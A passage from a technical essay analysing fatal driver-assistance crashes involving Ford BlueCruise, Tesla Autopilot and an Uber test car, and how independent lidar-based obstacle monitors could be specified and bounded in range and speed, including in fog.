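- the raw images or echoes from the same moments

The first two can rule out the possibility that the driver had switched the system off, but they cannot show a shared failure. That requires evidence that the object was present in the raw data but absent from the common output, and that no function using that output responded to it.

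### Findings, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded that the Fords' collision warning and AEB likely could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. In the San Antonio crash, it named the inability of the system, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. In the Philadelphia crash, it named two contributing causes: the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and the way Ford had combined its speed-limit function with BlueCruise, which allowed the driver to go that fast.

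The board criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off AEB while using BlueCruise, and recommended that new vehicles require it to be on. That is sensible, but it would have made no difference in these two crashes, where AEB was already on. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that BlueCruise has required AEB since version 1.4; the two cars ran version 1.0. According to CBT News, the board concluded that the crashes would have happened even with an updated version.

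A recommendation to the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum operating speeds, based on what the whole system can do, comes closer to the technical problem. BlueCruise could run at up to 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph with hands on the wheel, far above the speeds at which anyone had tested the car's AEB against a stopped vehicle. A federal standard that applies to most new vehicles from September 2029 will partly cover such speeds. None of the six new recommendations includes separate sensing or detection for AEB, so a manufacturer could follow all of them and still leave AEB and cruise control dependent on the same fusion output.

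Ford told WardsAuto that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol had been a key factor. The first claim is compatible with the NTSB's account, in which the equipment worked as Ford had designed it but did not respond to the stopped cars. The second fits Philadelphia, where the Ford's driver was impaired. In San Antonio, police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver, but the driver of the stopped Honda had been drinking. Noble reports that Ford also maintained that how AEB functioned was not found to be a factor in either crash, which is hard to reconcile with the probable cause the NTSB gave for San Antonio.

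Unlike the NTSB, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can compel a recall. It has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. When it moved the inquiry to a more detailed second stage in January 2025, it counted 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving the Fords under investigation and comparable models. Automotive Dive reports that the first stage had found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise. NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time of the NTSB's findings, according to Shepardson of Reuters.

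### Earlier crashes with other causes

Four earlier NTSB investigations, all of crashes in 2018 and 2019, show that the same outcome can arise in different ways.

In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was following another vehicle in slow traffic. That vehicle changed lanes and exposed a fire truck parked in the Tesla's lane. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated from about 21 mph to 31 mph towards its set speed. It gave a collision warning about half a second before it hit the truck, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not activate. Nobody was hurt. Because the system missed the truck, losing the vehicle ahead made the planner speed up towards the truck rather than hold its speed.

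The same failure was fatal two months later in Mountain View, California. Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane into the widening area between the highway and an exit, where a concrete barrier stood behind a crash cushion. No longer following a vehicle ahead, the car accelerated from about 62 to 71 mph. It gave no warning and did not apply emergency braking. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance to detect such a cushion. The barrier was a permanent part of the road, so a map could have shown it.

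In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, hit the side of a truck's trailer at 69 mph as the truck slowly crossed the highway. The Tesla's driver died. Neither Autopilot nor AEB slowed the car. Tesla told investigators that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as an object or threat. A crossing truck poses much of the same problem for radar as a stopped one, because a vehicle moving straight across the road has almost the same closing speed as a stationary one.

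The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had detected her before the crash. As described above, its software kept reclassifying her and discarding her earlier positions, but two other design decisions also kept the car from braking hard. The software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed any response for one second so that a false alarm would not cause hard braking. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still avoid the collision, which was no longer possible. Otherwise, it would alert the operator and slow the car gradually.

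The car was a Volvo XC90 with a factory-fitted AEB system that used its own sensors and software. Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their computer was driving. They were concerned that the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the encounter with its AEB active, in 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Although Volvo was simulating its own product, these results are the closest available in any of these cases to a direct comparison between the shared perception and an independent channel.

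### Sorting the cases by cause

The six crashes fall under four causes, sometimes more than one at a time.

| Crash | What the system did with the obstacle | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, 2018 | No sign of detection; car accelerated | Never detected |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | No consistent detection or tracking | Never detected as a threat |
| San Antonio, 2024 | No braking request; fusion data lost | Never detected, or detected but filtered |
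| Philadelphia, 2024 | No report until 0.4 s before impact, then zero confidence | Detected too late, then filtered |
| Culver City, 2018 | Warning 0.5 s before impact, no braking | Detected too late; braking withheld |
| Tempe, 2018 | Detected 5.6 s before impact, repeatedly reclassified | Reclassified; braking then limited, and separate AEB disabled |

How to fix a safety monitor depends on the cause of the failure. If the shared perception never detects an obstacle, the monitor needs another channel to detect it. When software has detected an object and then filtered it out, a monitor could still use the detection by reading the data before the filter. But it would then face the problem the filter was meant to solve, and would need another way to tell a stopped car from a bridge.

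Reclassification is easier to deal with. A monitor that tracks positions regardless of class would have kept the Tempe pedestrian's history, because it can calculate that an object is moving into the car's path without classifying it as a bicycle or a person. Better perception does not help where braking has been limited or disabled. An engineer who adds a second detector to such a car also has to check that nothing between the detector and the brakes can block or delay its command.

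The late detections in Philadelphia and Culver City fit the scheme least well. Both systems reported something, but too late for the car to stop. A count of detected and undetected obstacles would still class both cases as successes.

### The driver's part

Each of these cars had a person responsible for watching the road, and the NTSB named that person's inattention among the causes of every crash. In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen and looked ahead for no more than about one of the last five seconds. The Philadelphia driver was holding what appeared to be a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone.

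This explains why nobody braked by hand, but not why AEB failed to brake, since AEB exists for drivers who do not respond. The driver's failure also does not show that the scene was hard to see. In both Ford crashes, another driver saw the stopped vehicles and steered around them, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control.

A supervising driver is in effect another channel and, unlike AEB, does not rely on the car's radar or camera. The driver is still not independent of the automation, because the driver's attention depends on how the automation behaves. When a system handles the road well for weeks, users come to believe that watching is unnecessary, and they are then least likely to be looking when it misses something. The NTSB found overreliance of this kind in both Ford crashes. Its investigation of a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, had already found that the car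 detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use.

Ford's cars also had a camera that monitored the driver's gaze. It classed both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds before each crash. In San Antonio, any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the distraction timer. In Philadelphia, the software could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. So the car's check on the driver failed in the same few seconds as its check on the road ahead, though for unrelated technical reasons.

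### Counts and the crashes that did not happen

The largest official review of such cases was NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which closed in April 2024. NHTSA examined 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three patterns. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit more slowly. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to have played a part. Its main criticism was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had issued a software update as a recall remedy in December 2023, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate. Noble reports that the agency has since been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, after several crashes, one of them fatal.

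In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance device that owners add to their existing cars, over five crashes in which three people died. The dependency graph for such a car has to include both the device and the factory equipment. Even if the factory AEB worked before the device was installed, an assessor has to establish whether it still does.

None of these counts gives the probability that a system misses a stopped car. Calculating that would require the number of demands, meaning the times a car met a stopped vehicle in its path. Ten crashes could come from 20 such encounters or from 10,000, for a failure rate of 50 percent or 0.1 percent. Federal rules require a report only if a crash involves a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle, so there is no report when AEB stops the car in time.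 The NTSB cites research showing that collision warning and AEB reduce the number and severity of crashes, so there are certainly many successes.

Some failures also go unreported. If the software misses a stopped car and the driver brakes in time, perception has failed as it did in San Antonio, but no crash follows. The investigated cases are those in which both the software and the driver failed, so they are a poor sample for measuring how perception alone fails.

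Comparisons between manufacturers are also unreliable, because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes. From July 2021 to December 2025, according to the NTSB, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes with partial automation, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford submitted 35. Tesla's cars notify the company of most crashes automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post in an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

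The NTSB has recommended that cars with partial automation record whether AEB and the other assistance functions were available, whether they engaged and what faults they had. This would help with crashes like the one in San Antonio. But the recommendation would amend the rule on crash recorders, which store data around a crash. Encounters where AEB worked, or where an alert driver made up for its failure, would still be missing unless manufacturers logged them separately.

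## Deciding what the guard must detect

To prevent the San Antonio crash, a second channel only had to report, early enough for the Ford to stop, that something solid stood in the lane. It did not have to recognise the stopped Honda as a car, so its task was much smaller than the one the neural networks perform. Engineers who add such a channel need a specification that states precisely which outputs are correct for which inputs and is simple enough for a small, highly trusted monitor to check while the car drives.

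Sha's sorting program had such a specification, which required the items to be in order with none missing. Parts of perception allow a similar check, but recognition does not.

### Why "pedestrian" has no formal definition

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. The module receives a grid of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for identifying the grids that show a person, who may be crouching, carrying a ladder or half hidden by a van. The researchers suggest that writing a specification may be impossible if the task amounts to a version of the Turing test, where the standard is human behaviour. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the point to any network that mimics human perception, for which the right answer is what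 a competent human would say.

A partial definition raises the same difficulty. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a rule that defines a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head. Logic can express the rule exactly, but "leg" is as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian". The paper calls this the grounding problem and suggests specification languages closer to images, such as models that describe a body as a set of movable parts. Engineers have successfully used such models to detect pedestrians, so a monitor that contained one would also be a perception system.

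*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a specification for pedestrian detection might contain: pose, extent, movement and activity, along with variations in lighting, occlusion and clothing. The specification would also state the required detection range, timing and limits on uncertainty for each driving situation. The list helps engineers plan tests in which they already know who is in the scene. On the road, a monitor would have to find the pedestrian before it could check any of these items.

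Another approach is to let a network define what the guard must detect. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network to recognise stop signs and using it as the specification for the first. Regulators or certification bodies might provide such networks. But a proof against this specification shows only that the two networks agree, so it would not catch a stop sign that both miss. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) also uses a partly learned specification, for an Audi network that computes where the car should go next. The learned part is attached close to that network's output, so a monitor that used it would share most of the network's layers.

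*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin et al.) proposes using simulators as a source of specifications, since a simulator has an exact record of what it put in each scene. This helps during development, but a car on the road has no such record.

### A requirement without recognition

Seshia and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the network. For an emergency braking system, they write:

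G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", AV is the automated vehicle, and Δ is the minimum safe distance between it and any object. The formula contains no object classes, but it does not help if the distance comes from an object list that omits the Honda, so a monitor also needs a requirement for the channel that measures the distance.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives the detection requirement by removing everything unnecessary for avoiding a collision. The guard must report any solid object in the space the vehicle will pass through before it can stop, with a bounded error in the object's distance. It does not need to classify the object.

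They can drop the class because avoiding each obstacle separately is equivalent to avoiding all the space that obstacles occupy. If x is the car's position and O₁ to O_M are the regions occupied by M obstacles, then

x ∉ O₁ and x ∉ O₂ and … and x ∉ O_M ⇔ x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

The right-hand side doesn't require labels or boundaries between obstacles. The equivalence holds at each moment, but the regions can move, so a monitor that looks several seconds ahead needs their future positions, which the derivation assumes are known.

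Bansal and colleagues decide which obstacles matter by comparing where each obstacle and the car could be within the time the car needs to stop. If the two areas overlap, the channel must report the obstacle. In their recordings of real traffic, the channel would have had to report 7,565 of 93,030 labelled obstacles. With the values from the earlier RSS example, a car at 75 mph needs 6.25 seconds and about 116 m to stop. The obstacle's speed also matters, and a monitor that cannot measure it reliably has to assume a high one.

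The monitor can ignore an object that is high enough to clear the vehicle's roof completely. For any other object, a view from above is sufficient. Under this rule, the trailer in the Delray Beach crash would count as an obstacle despite the open space beneath it. A usable requirement also needs a minimum height, because a car can drive over some objects. Bansal and colleagues use 10 cm in an example.

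Distance must stay in the requirement, but only an overestimate can cause a collision. If the channel reports an obstacle as too close, the car merely brakes earlier than necessary, although this may still endanger traffic behind. The requirement is therefore one-sided:

d_reported ≤ d_true + e

Here d is the distance between the nearest points of the car and the obstacle, and e is the largest permitted overestimate. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues set e to 10 cm plus 5 percent of the true distance, or 3.1 m at 60 m. Learned distance estimators usually lack such a bound, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* points out, although perception contracts can sometimes provide one.

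Because the requirement allows distances that are too short, the channel does not have to report an object completely hidden behind another. If it reports a wall, the car will avoid the wall and therefore the vehicles on the other side. But a child could still run out from behind a parked van, so the monitor still needs the RSS rule for hidden road users.

Bansal and colleagues reduce the obstacle's shape to a line that the car must not cross. They draw a circle around the car's sensor that passes through the obstacle's nearest point, then take a segment of the tangent at that point. They recalculate the line with each new scan.

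Coverage is the share of this line that the report must include. Their tests require 75 percent, and they argue that errors in coverage matter less than errors in distance. For a vehicle partly in the lane, however, 75 percent is too lenient. Suppose a truck 2.5 m wide stands on the shoulder with 40 cm of it in the lane. A report could omit a quarter of the truck's width, about 62 cm, including all 40 cm in the lane, and still count as a detection. It would be safer to apply the percentage to the part of the obstacle inside the swept space.

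*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a class-agnostic detector that works at a much smaller scale. A factory robot projects a line of light about 50 cm ahead, and any object that breaks the line triggers a warning. In laboratory tests, the system detected all medium and large objects, whether human body parts, tools or machine components. It missed objects in fewer than 5 percent of trials, mostly outside its best detection region. A car on a highway needs the same ability at more than 100 m, which lidar and geometric detection can provide only under stated conditions.

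### Where the smaller requirement fails

Steam, spray and plastic bags can reflect lidar pulses, just as solid obstacles do. If engineers require the monitor to report everything that reflects, the car may brake hard for a bag when a truck is close behind. If they require it to report only solid things, it has to distinguish a bag from a rock, so it faces the recognition problem again. Bansal and colleagues exclude dust, smoke, fog and rain from their guarantee. Comparing several scans can remove some brief false detections, but it does not show whether a cardboard box is empty or full of bricks.

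A pothole is dangerous because something solid is missing, so detecting it takes a second requirement that there is road surface everywhere the wheels will run. Whether kerbs and debris count as obstacles depends on the lower height limit. With a limit of 10 cm, many kerbs count, and a car turning close to one may brake needlessly if the monitor predicts the car's path inaccurately. An 8 cm steel bar does not count, although it could burst a tyre at 75 mph. Lowering the limit would include the bar, but also more harmless bumps and litter.

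The height test can fail on hills if the monitor projects the road ahead at the same angle as the road beneath the car. Suppose a car is climbing a 5 percent grade that levels off just ahead. At 100 m, the projected road is 5 m above the real one, so an overhead sign with 5.5 m of clearance appears to be only half a metre above the road, and the car brakes for it. The reverse error is more dangerous. If the car is on level ground at the foot of the same grade, a vehicle stopped 100 m up the slope is 5 m above the projected road, so the monitor may ignore it as an overhead sign. The test therefore needs the height of the road near the object.

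To predict that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will step into the car's path, a system has to recognise her as a person and perhaps detect where she is looking. A class-agnostic monitor can only treat every object as something that might move. At 30 mph, with the same response time and braking, the car needs 2.9 seconds and 24 m to stop, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers more than 4 m in that time. The monitor would therefore have to react to every lamp post and litter bin within about 4 m of the car's path, which would make most city streets impassable.

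If the monitor instead waits until the pedestrian enters the path, it may react too late. Someone who steps out 10 m ahead leaves only about 3 m for braking after the half-second response. Learned labels would let the monitor ignore lamp posts, but it would then also ignore a pedestrian mislabelled as a post. In practice, the planner has to keep much of the responsibility for anticipating pedestrians.

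On a site where an operator controls who is present, markings can make people detectable without learned recognition. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle that detects people by the reflective strips on their safety vests. The guaranteed range for an unobstructed strip facing the lidar is approximately

r = w / (2 tan(α/2))

where w is the width of the strip and α the angle between neighbouring laser beams. A 5 cm strip gives about 3.6 m, well over the vehicle's 1.4 m stopping distance, and the tests closely matched the calculation. With the finer lidar in the data that Bansal and colleagues used, where α is 0.136 degrees, a range of 116 m would require a strip about 28 cm wide. The larger obstacle on public roads is that nobody can require every pedestrian to wear one.

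To guard against running a red light, a monitor needs the colour of the light and the lanes it controls. Detecting obstacles is not enough, because the junction may be empty when the car enters it, and by the time crossing traffic appears the car may be unable to stop. For signs, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a statistical requirement from the safety target for the whole system. The learned detector needs a hit probability of about 0.82 to 0.91, and further software confirms a sign after at least six detections in a series. Engineers can test this rate in advance, but they cannot use it to tell whether the network has missed the sign ahead.

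### People as the reference

Where recognition has no formal definition, researchers can measure human performance and turn it into a requirement. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change to an image should not affect a vision system's decision if it does not affect a person's.

Researchers degraded photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. They scored each visible change from 0 (no loss of quality) to 1 (complete loss), using an established measure of how much visual information remains. About 2,000 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers estimated how much degradation people tolerated before their accuracy fell significantly, and set a second limit where people's answers stopped matching those they gave for the original images.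 For frost, the two limits were 0.84 and 0.91, so people still recognised cars after most of the measured visual information was lost.

Within those limits, a network must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images, and its answers must remain as consistent as they are under minimal changes. None of the 13 networks met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, though some came close. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, noise reduced accuracy by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, but the drop could have been as large as 1.5 points, allowing for sampling error. Several networks met the consistency target on average, but not with the required confidence.

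The accuracy requirement has a serious weakness as a safety standard because it compares each network with its own performance on clear images. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network that is right on only a third of the original images passes because it is also right on a third of the altered ones. A safety requirement would also need a minimum accuracy. The method also cannot run as a monitor in the car, because scoring the degradation requires the original image.

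Some of the same researchers later extended the comparison to the full range of degradation. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 14 kinds of image corruption with 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories. They plotted accuracy against visual change for people and for each network, then calculated

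human-relative score = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

A score of 1 means the network does at least as well as people at every level of degradation. No network matched people across the whole range, and the few that did better at particular levels were only slightly better. These results predate the networks of the past two years.

More recently, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) applied the human standard to obstacles on railways. Tagiew and Balaji explain that EU rules let regulators compare a new system with an existing one that has an acceptable safety record, and that the existing one can be a human driver. They published 711 measurements from 43 qualified train drivers in two simulators. Each driver sounded the horn on seeing an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 cm across, beside or on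 the track. The cubes stood for various objects, including people, so the task did not depend on the object's class. The published data include reaction times but not the number of missed cubes, which a regulator would need to set a limit on missed detections.

Human performance may also be too low a standard. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji cite, observers detected a person near the track at a median distance of 240 m by day but less than 60 m at night. The car in the 75 mph example needs 116 m to stop, so a channel that only matched those observers at night would detect the person too late. Engineers should derive the required detection range for obstacles in the path from the stopping distance, and use human comparisons for tasks such as recognising signs, where stopping distance does not determine the right answer.

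### What a monitor can check

In the table, "physics" means a monitor can check the result against measurements while the car drives. "Human judgement" means engineers can compare the system's answers with people's in tests beforehand. "Not at run time" means the information needed for a check is unavailable when the car has to act.

| Perception task | Possible check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
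| Find a solid object in the swept space | Physics | Steam, spray and bags can cause false detections |
| Measure the distance to its nearest point | Physics | The measurement needs a proven error bound |
| Decide whether a sign or bridge clears the roof | Physics | The monitor needs the road height near the object |
| Find a pothole | Physics | The road surface needs a separate requirement |
| Recognise a pedestrian or cyclist | Human judgement | The class has no formal definition over pixels |
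| Read a traffic light or sign | Human judgement | A tested success rate does not reveal an error at the next junction |
| Decide whether debris is harmless | Human judgement | People cannot always tell from its appearance |
| Predict whether a pedestrian will step out | Not at run time | The outcome is still in the future |
| Find a child completely hidden by a van | Not at run time | The car's sensors have no view of the child |
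| Decide whether an image is clear enough by the human standard | Not at run time | The car has no undamaged image for comparison |

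## Detecting obstacles by geometry, without recognising them

A lidar measures distances directly, so a monitor can find solid objects in its data with trigonometry and a few fixed thresholds. Engineers can calculate in advance which obstacles this monitor will detect, which they cannot yet do for a neural network trained to recognise cars. The same calculation gives the highest speed at which the monitor can still stop the car in time.

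### From laser returns to obstacles

Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss, in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, describe a widely used method of this kind, called Depth Clustering. It has four steps:

1. **Build a range image.** A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, for example 16, 32 or 64. Each laser fills one row of the image, each direction of rotation fills one column, and each pixel holds a distance. Neighbouring pixels come from neighbouring beams, so the program does not have to search a three-dimensional cloud for nearby points.
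2. **Calculate the slope between successive returns.** For two returns in the same column, the slope is α = atan2(Δz, Δx), where Δz is their difference in height and Δx their horizontal separation. It is close to 0 degrees on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on the back of a car.
3. **Remove the ground.** The program starts in the bottom row, where the beams land nearest the vehicle, and labels returns as ground if the slope there is below 45 degrees. The label then spreads to neighbouring pixels whose slope differs by less than 5 degrees. It stops at the foot of an obstacle, where the slope jumps.
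4. **Group the remaining returns into objects.** If two neighbouring beams separated by an angle ψ measure distances d₁ and d₂, with d₁ the longer, the program calculates β = atan2(d₂ sin ψ, d₁ − d₂ cos ψ). If β exceeds 10 degrees, it assigns both returns to the same object.

For example, two beams 0.2 degrees apart that measure 30 m and 30.1 m give a β of about 46 degrees, so the program groups them. If the second beam measures 35 m, β is about 1 degree and the program separates them.

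Ground removal and grouping took 13 milliseconds for a 64-beam scan on one core of a laptop processor. The method assumes that the sensor is roughly level, that the ground curves only gently, and that the lowest beams hit the ground. Deleting every return below a fixed height would be simpler but would fail when the vehicle pitches or the road is uneven.

Step 3 matters most for safety, because an obstacle labelled as ground is discarded. Errors in step 4 are usually less serious. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss report that a wall nearly parallel to the beams may break into several segments. A monitor that only has to locate solid surfaces can still use those segments.

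### How tall an obstacle must be

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, analyse step 3 to obtain a detectability model, a formula stating which obstacles the program is guaranteed to find at which distances. The model has three constraints:

- **Beam return.** Every beam that meets a solid surface within range, including the road, must produce a measurable return from the first surface it meets.
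- **Width.** The obstacle must be at least as wide as the gap between neighbouring columns of beams. For the lidar in their road data, with columns 0.136 degrees apart, this is about 18 cm at 75 m.
- **Ground point.** At least one beam must hit the road before the obstacle. The lowest beam of that lidar reaches the road 6.7 m from the sensor, so anything closer needs additional sensors.

To derive the model, take a lidar mounted at height H above a flat road. A beam that points down at an angle ξᵣ has the following height at distance D:

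hᵣ(D) = H − D tan ξᵣ

Suppose an obstacle with a vertical front stands at D. Let r be the lowest beam still above the road at D, so the beam below it, r − 1, has already hit the road.

If the obstacle is at least as tall as hᵣ₊₁(D), beams r and r + 1 both hit it. The program then calculates slopes of 0 degrees along the road, some angle αᵣ from the road to the first return on the obstacle, and 90 degrees between the two returns on the obstacle. The two jumps in slope add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more. Bansal and colleagues set the detection threshold at 10 degrees, so the program always detects this obstacle.

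If only beam r hits the obstacle, the program must rely on αᵣ. This angle is steep if the last return from the road is just in front of the obstacle. If that return is several metres in front of it, αᵣ may fall below 10 degrees, in which case the program treats the obstacle as road.

Neighbouring beams separated by an angle of δ radians are about δD apart at distance D. The lowest beam above the road can be up to δD high, and the next up to 2δD, so an obstacle taller than 2δD always intercepts both beams and meets the two-return condition. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which adapts the model to an air taxi, also requires two consecutive returns and describes this simplification as pessimistic.

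Bansal and colleagues use the full condition, including the cases where one return is enough. The minimum height then rises and falls with distance, depending on where the beams land. They draw a straight line that is never below this jagged curve, which gives the form Bansal and colleagues also use in Synergistic Simplex:

y ≥ kx + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the threshold. For the 64-beam lidar in the road data, the curve itself stayed below 0.5 m over the full 75 m range.

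Bansal and colleagues also derive conditions for sloping obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, changes in road gradient and errors in the measured distances. The program cannot detect an obstacle whose surface slopes at less than the threshold angle, so it could miss a loading ramp lying in the lane.

The proof covers only the separation of ground from obstacles. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss smooth the slopes before this step to suppress bad measurements, and the complete program also filters noise and groups points afterwards. A filter that discards groups with very few points could delete an obstacle that the model counts as detected. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits these later steps, so anyone who relies on the guarantee has to analyse them too.

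### Tests on recorded traffic and in simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from the 202 validation scenes of the Waymo Open Dataset. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison accepted 7,402 as detected and flagged the other 163. The authors inspected the flagged cases by eye and found that in 153, the label was larger than the obstacle or out of position. In the other ten, all from consecutive frames, the program had split one vehicle into two boxes. The authors concluded that the program had missed no obstacles.

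The result supports the model, but it does not give a reliable rate of missed detections. The 7,565 cases are not independent, because the same vehicle in successive frames counts as separate obstacles. Waymo's annotators also drew the labels on lidar data, so an object with no lidar returns would probably be missing from the reference too. The test did not count false detections.

The simulation combined the program with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path. The initial speed ranged from 5 to 40 m/s and the initial distance from 10 to 100 m. There were three configurations: Apollo alone, full braking from the start, and Apollo with the obstacle removed from its output but the safety layer active. Each combination of speed, distance and configuration was repeated ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs.

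The detectability model gave a safe speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). Below that speed, the safety layer failed to prevent a collision only where immediate full braking also failed. Above it, the safety layer allowed more collisions than immediate full braking did.

This speed depends on optimistic assumptions. The car must stop within about 21 m, the distance at which it detects a surface 0.75 m high, the authors' figure for the back of a sedan. They assume braking at 7.5 m/s² and a computing delay of 10 milliseconds, although the worst times they measured were 38 milliseconds for obstacle detection and 10 for handling the fault. With the half-second response and 6 m/s² braking from the earlier RSS example, the car could stop within the same 21 m only from 47 km/h or less.

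### From detection range to speed

For a car with response time L and braking a, the RSS distance to a stopped obstacle, without the extra acceleration during the response time, is

D = vL + v² / (2a)

Solving for the speed gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With a detection range of 75 m, a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the highest speed from which a vehicle can stop within that range is 27.1 m/s, or 98 km/h (61 mph). With a tenth of the range, it is 25 km/h (16 mph). The Ford in San Antonio was travelling at 74.7 mph. Under the same assumptions, a lidar channel with a range of 75 m would have reduced the impact speed to about 46 mph but would not have prevented the crash.

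Many current long-range automotive lidars are specified to detect a target that reflects 10 percent of the light at 200 m or more. In principle, 200 m is enough to stop from 166 km/h. The vertical spacing of the beams is then often the limit, because a distant obstacle may fit between them. The table applies the two-return bound, with the same response time and braking and a maximum range of 200 m.

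| Vertical beam spacing | Surface 0.75 m high | Object 0.15 m high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34° (average for the simulated 32-beam lidar) | 16 m, 40 km/h | 3 m, 14 km/h |
| 0.2° | 107 m, 119 km/h | 21 m, 48 km/h |
| 0.1° | 200 m, 166 km/h | 43 m, 72 km/h |
| 0.05° | 200 m, 166 km/h | 86 m, 105 km/h |

Finer beam spacing can therefore make it possible to detect stopped cars by geometry at highway speed, but debris remains difficult to detect. The program will often detect a low object earlier than the table indicates, because the beams move across the object as the car approaches. A monitor cannot rely on this earlier detection when it sets a speed limit.

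The beam-return constraint also becomes harder to meet at long range. A dark car may reflect less than the 10 percent assumed in the specification. A beam from a sensor 2 m above the road meets the surface 116 m away at an angle of only 1 degree, and most of its light continues forward instead of returning. A manufacturer's range figure therefore needs to be checked for both dark obstacles and the road.

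### What fog does to the range

*Perception Simplex* offers a rule of thumb for bad weather. The attenuation coefficient σ measures how quickly the air weakens the beam, and the rule reduces the lidar's range in proportion:

R_fog = (σ_clear / σ_fog) × R_clear

The paper uses typical coefficients of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog. A lidar with a range of 75 m would then reach 7.5 m in haze, which would restrict the car to 25 km/h, and 75 cm in fog, which would restrict it to 4.5 km/h.

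These figures are far too low, because the rule assumes that the air alone limits a lidar's range. Even in perfectly clear air, light scattered by an obstacle spreads out on its way back, so the echo weakens with the square of the distance. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models the additional loss in fog as exp(−2αR) over the round trip, where α is the attenuation coefficient. Combining both effects, and neglecting the small loss in clear air, gives

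R_fog × exp(α × R_fog) = R_clear

The next table compares the two calculations for a lidar with a range of 75 m in clear air. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent, as *FogDrive* defines it, so α is about 3 divided by the visibility.

| Visibility | Range by the rule of thumb | Range with spreading included | Speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km (haze) | 7.5 m | 70 m | 94 km/h |
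| 165 m (light fog) | 0.4 m | 38 m | 67 km/h |
| 100 m (moderate fog) | 0.25 m | 30 m | 59 km/h |
| 50 m (dense fog) | 0.1 m | 21 m | 47 km/h |

The available measurements fit the second calculation better. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) tested four lidars in a fog chamber with a panel that reflected 90 percent of the light. When visibility was below 40 m, the maximum detection distance was well under 25 m. The second calculation gives 19 m at a visibility of 40 m, although the tested sensors differed from the one assumed here. The first calculation doesn't fit this result because it gives a range of less than a metre in much thinner fog.

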